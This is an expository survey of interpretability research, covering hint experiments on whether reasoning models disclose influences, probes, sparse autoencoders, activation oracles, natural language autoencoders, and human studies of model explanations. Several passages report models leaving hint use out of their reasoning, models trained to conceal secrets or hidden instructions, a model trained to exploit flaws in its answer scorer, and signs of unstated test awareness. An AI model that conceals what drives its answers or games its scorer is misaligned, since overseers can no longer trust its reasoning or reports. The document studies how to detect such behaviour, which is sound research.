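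### How often the reasoning mentions a hint

Hint experiments test whether a model's written reasoning mentions something known to have affected its answer. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint to test whether models disclose what influenced their answers. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

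Young repeated the experiment on 12 models with publicly available weights, in 41,832 runs. The rate of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended more on the model family and training method than on size. The rate also depends on how the reasoning is judged. Three automated methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

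A user who sees only the final answer learns much less. Young's second study searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

For gpt-oss-120b, the reasoning contained such words in 93% of cases, and the answer contained them in none. The 11.8% could be too high or too low. The search words included common ones like "pattern" and "source", which can appear in long reasoning by chance. On the other hand, some of the wrong answers may have been the model's own mistakes, with no influence to mention.

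### Hints that take work to decode

If hard tasks force a model to write out its computation, a hint that takes work to decode should show up in the reasoning. Dhoot and colleagues tested this on eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The simple hint stated a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. The complex hint gave it as a calculation, such as "option number (3 × 17 + 4) mod 4", to take an invented example. Their main measure was

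Δ = share of questions where the model follows the hint without mentioning it − share where it picks the same answer without a hint

Suppose a model picks the hinted answer on 40 of 100 questions, leaves the hint out of its reasoning on 25 of those, and would have picked that answer on 5 questions even without the hint. Then Δ is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20.

With simple hints, Δ ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron3-120b to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 0.05 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but its reasoning almost always mentioned them. Models that followed hints more often did not necessarily omit them from their reasoning more often. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often, but its rate of omitting them was only average.

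These results support reading the reasoning when a task is hard for the particular model. The experiment can't show why the models rarely followed complex hints without mentioning them. They may have failed to decode the hints, or they may have decided against using them once the calculation was written out. The need to write out reasoning isn't the whole explanation either. Dhoot and colleagues tried four more kinds of complex hint, some of which the models could decode without any reasoning. Even then, the models followed a hint without mentioning it at most 30% of the time.

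Mentioning hints may therefore be partly a habit from training, which later training could change. Dhoot and colleagues looked for such changes in OLMo-3, whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. After training on example answers, the model followed simple hints most often but also acknowledged them most, sometimes describing how it gave up its own correct answer. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, it followed fewer hints but more often presented the hinted answer as its own conclusion. The final stage did not reverse this drop in acknowledgement. The study covers only one model family, so other training methods may have different effects.

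### What a mention of the hint proves

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) points out that a model could be made to mention hints that had no effect on its answer. This would raise the acknowledgment rate but make the reasoning less faithful.

Planted hints are also a narrow test. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hints but by only 2 on more general questions. They also searched ordinary conversations for unexpected behaviour, and found many cases in reasoning models whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible reasoning.

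A person who sees a leaked answer key mentioned in a model's reasoning can discard the answer. The lack of a mention is much weaker evidence that the model didn't use a key, particularly on questions that are easy for the model.

### Probes

A language model computes internal numbers, called activations, at each position in the text. They include the hidden state that Steerling splits into concepts. A probe is a simple model that predicts some property of the text from activations, usually a logistic regression on the hidden state, fitted to labelled examples. To build a probe for happiness, a researcher would run the language model on posts labelled as happy or not, record the hidden state at the last token of each post, and fit the regression's weights to predict the labels. Logistic regression is a transparent kind of model, but the probe's thousands of inputs have no names, so a person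 can see what it predicts but not why.

A probe that works on new texts shows that the information is present, but Madsen and colleagues emphasize that this doesn't show the model uses it. For example, a model's activations may reveal the language of a maths problem even if the model would give the same answer in any language. To test whether the model uses the information, the researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes. A probe also covers only properties that someone thought to label.

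### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders look for features without labels. They are needed because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, explain that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others. The autoencoder tries to recover those directions. In the notation of Kulkarni and colleagues, it computes

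z = σ(E(v − b)) and v̂ = Dz + b

Here v is the activation, z holds the strength of each feature, and v̂ is the reconstruction. E and D are learned matrices, b is a learned baseline, and σ sets weak features to zero. Training minimizes

‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of all the feature strengths, and it favours explanations with few active features.

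Suppose an activation is (3, 4), the baseline is zero and λ is 0.1. The autoencoder could rebuild it exactly from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. If it has also learned the direction (0.6, 0.8), it can rebuild the activation from that feature alone with strength 5, for a penalty of 0.5. The formula doesn't require that direction to mean anything to a person. A person or a language model names it afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most.

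Some features take part in the model's computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the Texas feature. However, the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate the original, and analyzing this one prompt took a lot of work.

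Changing a feature that matches a named concept doesn't always produce that concept in a model's output. Kulkarni and colleagues extracted features from an image network and scored them on how well they matched a named concept and how reliably changing them produced that concept in the output of a connected model. About 39% of the features were above average on the first score, 44% on the second and 19% on both. If the two scores were unrelated, 17% would be above average on both, so a clear name is of very little help in predicting whether a feature can be used to control the output.

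### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a language model works with, probes built from their features should need less data and cope better with errors. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognizing whether a newspaper headline had appeared on the front page. The paper compared logistic regression on 16 or 128 selected features with five ordinary methods applied directly to the model's activations.

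To keep the comparison fair, the study considered an analyst who tries every available method and keeps the one with the best validation AUC. Adding the sparse autoencoder to the analyst's options slightly lowered the average test AUC, although the analyst chose it for 14 of the 113 tasks. It also gave no meaningful gain when there were few examples or the classes were very unequal. Ordinary logistic regression did better than the feature-based probe when labels were wrong or the test texts differed from the training texts.

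*Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports only marginal improvements from a newer sparse autoencoder design on the same 113 data sets. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders with parts frozen at random values came within 3% to 8% of fully trained ones when probes used five features. Much of these probes' success evidently doesn't depend on the autoencoder having learned the right directions.

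These tests all supply the ordinary probe with labels for the property of interest. They don't measure how well a sparse autoencoder can reveal something that nobody thought to label, which is the main reason to use one.

### Models that answer questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) start with a copy of the model under study. They give the copy a prompt in which the original model's activations replace some of the words, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They train the copy on about a million examples with known answers, including some where it must predict the words before or after the activations.

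The team then tried the oracles on models trained to withhold information. Some of these models produced clues to a secret word but never output the word itself. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. For models following a hidden instruction, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The prompt didn't reveal the secrets, so these answers can't have come from it alone.

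In ordinary use, the source of an answer is harder to identify. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that text, as any reader could. An oracle can also fail to name a concept that is present, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). Its answers do not show how certain they are. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

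### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for a question. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short description, and another turns the description back into an activation. The two train together to minimize

‖h − R(D(h))‖²

where D writes the description and R reconstructs the activation h from it. Before this, both copies practise on summaries of text, since without that step some descriptions turned into gibberish. For three Claude models, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

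Researchers can test the descriptions by editing them. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line suggested it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the ending about half the time, so the planned rhyme was present in the model and had some influence on what it wrote.

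But many details in the descriptions are false. A description of a text about Korean historical records might name a source that the text never mentions. Broad themes are right more often than specific details, and claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the training target can't fix this, because a description may identify an activation without describing it correctly. If the first copy always wrote "a king" for texts about Korean history, the second could learn what that phrase stood for, even when no king was involved. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) supports this argument. With longer training on the small model Qwen3-8B, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing the method behind a maths answer and when a book was written. A short final training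 stage that rewarded true claims made the descriptions more accurate.

The descriptions can still contain information that the model doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period or a writer's native language. It was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so for these questions, having a stronger model read the text would be more useful than describing the weaker model's activations.

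Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized when it was being tested. In 10 of 16 tests, the descriptions suggested this in more than 5% of transcripts, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. In seven of those ten tests, the model never mentioned it in writing. Making the tests more realistic generally lowered the rate. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activations might reflect the artificial style of the prompts rather than a belief about being tested, since more realistic tests would also have less artificial prompts.

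### Whether internal information helps people predict behaviour

The descriptions helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. They referred to Russian well before the answer began, which led the team to suspect faulty training data. The team then found translated questions paired with answers still in the original language. However, Karvonen and Ong's team found that Claude could guess this cause, and those of three other published cases, from a description of the behaviour alone.

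They also ran a broader test in which an automated system looked for odd behaviour and then edited the prompt to find its cause. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts, but in 1 of 30 after the system renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour, either from the transcript alone or with help from a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder.

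None of the three improved its predictions, and the result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor. The natural language autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. It therefore didn't help the predictor tell which parts the model was using.

The tools do better on models with implanted secrets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated investigator a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. With the natural language autoencoder, the investigator could identify the underlying cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Karvonen and Ong's team suggest that an implanted secret stands out because it appears in the activations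 but nowhere in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and the activations represent it along with many other things.

For ordinary behaviour, editing the prompt and running the model again is often the better option. A full investigation cost Karvonen and Ong's team about $1 to $2, and the results show directly which edits change the behaviour. But simple edits can't establish, for instance, whether an unstated suspicion of being tested changed what a model did, and researchers have no independent answer to check the tools meant to detect that suspicion against.

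## Experiments on what people do with transparent models and explanations

The predictors in those tests were language models. Advocates of transparent models expect people to be able to predict a transparent model's output, catch its errors and make better decisions with its help. Experiments with human participants have tested each of these abilities, and success at one has not reliably led to success at the others.

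### Estimating apartment prices with a visible model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total, recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear regression. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway.

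The researchers varied whether the model used two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and whether participants saw its weights or only its prediction. After rounding, the two-input and eight-input models made the same prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. The hidden model was as simple as the visible one, so the experiment tests the effect of seeing the weights and doesn't compare a transparent model with a complex one.

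In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. Each time, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. A comparison group estimated prices without a model.

People who saw the two-input model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions. Those who saw the eight-input model's weights did worse than people who saw no weights. On ordinary apartments, having a model made people more accurate, though they would have done better by copying its predictions. People didn't follow the two-input model with visible weights more closely than the eight-input model with hidden weights.

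The last two apartments exposed a weakness of the model, which added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, so its two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by $700,000. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated figure than people who couldn't. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how far they were from the model's prediction for it, but in a later analysis, people who saw the weights made larger errors about the actual price. People with no model did best on this apartment. A repeat with 750 people and prices closer to the US average gave much the same results.

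### Why visible weights made errors harder to correct

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the weights distracted people from the odd layout of the apartment. Guessing the model's prediction may also have made people's own estimates worse. Those who saw the weights of the small model guessed its prediction well, so they already had an inflated number in mind when they made their own estimate.

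In another experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before hearing about any model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of 0.5. This weight was about the same for the small visible model and the large hidden one. When people could refer to their own first estimates, those who saw the model's internal weights corrected its errors about as well as those who didn't. Calling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

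The last experiment, with 800 people, dropped the guessing step and showed half of the participants a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again kept people closer to the inflated predictions when there was no warning, but the difference was not significant among those who saw one. This supports the explanation that the weights overloaded people, and it suggests that a warning could be a simple remedy if the software can recognize unusual cases. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also propose hiding the weights until a user asks for them.

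### Transparent models against explained opaque ones

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) compared transparent and opaque models in a survey of 168 people who worked in school education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education group used models that predicted whether a student would fail, and the real estate group used models that predicted whether a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one transparent model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one opaque model, a random forest with or without SHAP explanations. For each model, participants predicted its output for one case and named its most important input overall.

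Transparent and opaque models did not differ significantly as groups on either task, but individual models did. School staff were best at predicting the output of the forest without SHAP, while real estate workers were best with the forest that had SHAP. People did worst at naming the most important input when they had a tree, because many chose the input at the top or at the end of a branch. The input at the top affects every case, but one that appears in several later questions can matter more.

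These results are weaker evidence against transparency than they look. Each comparison had about 160 answers per group, so the margin of error on a difference could reach 11 percentage points. The introduction to every model listed how important each input was, so the second task tested whether people remembered and trusted that list, and a tree diagram gave them a reason to doubt it. Some participants also misread the question and named the input that mattered most for the one case in front of them.

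Bell and colleagues summarize their four measures (two tasks and two sets of ratings) as showing no difference, but their participants rated the transparent models as significantly more confusing. About a third of all ratings indicated confusion, and in the education survey, confused participants were worse at predicting the models, except for the forest without SHAP. Extra information may have confused them, or people who found the task hard may have been more likely to report confusion.

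### Whether a person and a model together beat either alone

An explanation can improve people's decisions and still leave them worse than the model's. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in earlier experiments. Some of those experiments appear below, along with one from the paper itself. The loan scores are on a scale where people alone score 0 and the model alone scores 1.

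| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Together, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting deceptive reviews, accuracy | 51% | 87% | 75% |
| Predicting income bracket, accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting low blood oxygen, AUC | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Predicting loan defaults, scaled score | 0 | 1 | 0.68 |
| Estimating apartment prices, average error | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |
| Judging beer reviews, accuracy (Bansal and colleagues) | 82% | 84% | 88% |

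In every earlier experiment in the table, the model scored higher alone than with a person. A model that is far more accurate than people leaves them few errors to correct. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases where the model was about as accurate as a person. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test.

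People working with the model were more accurate than either people or the model alone on every task, but the explanations weren't the reason for the improvement. On beer reviews, people were 89% accurate when they saw only the model's answer and its confidence, and 88% accurate when LIME also highlighted the words behind the answer. Accuracy was no higher with explanations written by a person, or with explanations that gave arguments for both answers when the model was unsure.

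The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the model's answer made people more likely to accept it, which raised their accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. If a model is right 84% of the time, a loss of 10.5 percentage points on its wrong answers cancels a gain of 2 points on its correct ones. This overreliance on the model occurred with beer reviews and logic questions. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious to people.

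Explanations can help only if they give people information they don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on judging the sentiment of text and found that the explanations contained little useful information beyond what people's own judgments reflected. In an experiment on detecting deception, by contrast, all three kinds of explanation improved decisions. Without help, most people can recognize a favourable review, but participants in the deceptive-review experiment in the table did hardly better than chance.

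### Feedback on whether the model was right

People may also need to find out when a model is wrong before they can use its explanations well. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined 74 studies from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. For each study, they compared how well the person and AI did together against the better of the two alone. The typical study had one session, 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on the right answers.

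When people got explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.31 standard deviations. If participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the loss would be about 3 points. When people got both explanations and feedback, the combination did better by 0.30 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations.

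Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants feedback in any condition, and none directly compared feedback with no feedback. The studies that gave feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Bansal and colleagues told their participants the right answer after every review, and explanations still didn't help more than showing the model's confidence alone. Feedback may therefore help people work with a model without making explanations more useful.

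It is also hard to provide in lending. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Doctors with explained predictions

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups, each of which diagnosed the same 20 cases. One group had no AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, an OpenAI model much less capable than those of late 2026. One of these groups saw only an answer, another saw a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, and the third saw an answer with step-by-step reasoning.

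The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the AI's answer. But the radiologists who saw the reasoning also got better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only an answer. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. They point out that this removed the cases where AI advice made the most difference. In a separate analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit came from the explanation.

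The form of the advice also seemed to affect overreliance. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the top diagnosis on the list 80% of the time, but followed the bare answer or the step-by-step reasoning about 30% of the time. The AI made different mistakes in each form, so some of this gap may come from the cases rather than the form.

Two smaller studies gave people a model's predictions first and then added explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), ten clinicians, mostly sonographers, estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The explanations came from a prototype network. The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days on their own and 15.7 days with the model's predictions. Adding explanations lowered it to 14.3 days, but this further change was not significant. The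 model's own average error was 9.4 days. Some clinicians did worse with explanations. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, which again was not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of the studies it covered, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

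In both studies, the explanations came last, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results. But as in the experiments with paid volunteers, an accurate prediction helped people considerably, and the explanation added little on average.

### Whether people recognize Steerling's concepts

Madsen and colleagues asked people to judge the names of Steerling's concepts. They showed each person a list of words that were unusually common in the training passages labelled with a concept. If "penalty" made up 2% of the words in passages labelled "football" and 0.1% of words overall, it would be 20 times as common there and would rank high on the list.

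Nine people saw word lists for 100 concepts and tried to name what each list was about. They rated 55% of the lists as forming a recognizable concept and 17% as incoherent. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, Steerling's names averaged 3.98, names written by other participants averaged 3.50, and names of different but similar concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

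The study is good evidence that a language model can name groups of related passages in terms people recognize. But the word lists came from labelled training text, so the study didn't test whether Steerling's activations match the names. It also didn't test whether people could predict Steerling's output or correct its mistakes.

### Feeling that one understands

Asking people to rate explanations is easier than testing what they can do with them, and the two methods often give different results. In Bansal and colleagues' beer-review experiment, 70% of people found the AI's help useful when it came with explanations written by a person, compared with 57% when they saw only its confidence, but the explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the small visible model than in the large hidden one, yet followed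 both equally closely.

Nicolson and colleagues found that explanations slightly raised clinicians' confidence in their own estimates without significantly changing their trust in the model. Clinicians who rated the explanations as helpful tended to become more accurate, with a correlation of −0.74 between their ratings and the change in their error. This is weak evidence that clinicians can tell when an explanation helps them, because it comes from only ten people.

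A person who trusts a faulty model more will make more mistakes, so higher trust is not a benefit in itself. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review by Rosenbacke and colleagues in which explanations sometimes raised clinicians' trust, sometimes lowered it and sometimes left it unchanged. Clear, short and clinically relevant explanations could raise it. These findings don't show whether the clinicians trusted the model in the right cases.

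### Paid volunteers and short tasks

Participants in most of these experiments had little at stake. Those in the first apartment experiment received $2.50 however accurate they were, so they had little reason to study the weights. Low stakes can't fully explain the poor results, since Bansal and colleagues paid for each correct answer and added a bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn just by copying the model.

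Professionals know more, but an experiment may not let them use that knowledge. Sonographers normally measure a fetus to estimate its age, but Nicolson and colleagues asked them to estimate it by eye. The school staff surveyed by Bell and colleagues knew nothing about the students except what was on the screen. Rudin's hope that judges will allow for information missing from a model applies only to people who have that information.

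The sessions were also short, about ten minutes for the surveys by Bell and colleagues and about 13 for the beer and book reviews. A loan officer who uses the same point score every day for a year might learn which applicants it scores wrongly, or might stop checking it. These experiments were too short to show which. Doctors have used the 2HELPS2B seizure score daily for much longer, and those in Texas often kept patients on the monitor longer than the score indicated. But nobody there used an opaque score for comparison, so the effect of transparency is unknown.

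### Transparency for developers and auditors

Defenders of transparent models can accept these results and reply that people making quick decisions are the wrong group to test. A developer or auditor may spend days studying a model before anyone uses it, and catching a fault at that stage protects everyone the model would have affected. On this view, a judge or nurse who uses the model doesn't need to study its weights.

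The apartment experiments are themselves an example. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the bathroom problem by reading the model's weights. They used it to predict where the model would go wrong and to design the unusual apartments, though seeing the same number did not help most participants. They note that such cases would have been harder to find with an opaque model. The doctors and researchers who noticed that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death from pneumonia likewise had time to ask why.

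However, examples like these include only the faults that people found, not those they missed. An auditor could also have found the bathroom fault by adding bathrooms and rerunning the model, but only after thinking to try it, as with the lender's postcodes. The poor guesses of people who saw eight weights suggest that the advantage of readable weights shrinks as a model grows, though an auditor with more time might do better.

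Technical training may not prevent overreliance. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations led data scientists to trust models too much when deciding whether to deploy them. Nicolson and colleagues cite work in which explanations failed to reveal that a model relied on misleading correlations. A direct test of whether transparency helps developers find faults would give them equally accurate transparent and opaque models with the same planted faults, let them run and inspect the models for several days, and count the faults they found and their false alarms.
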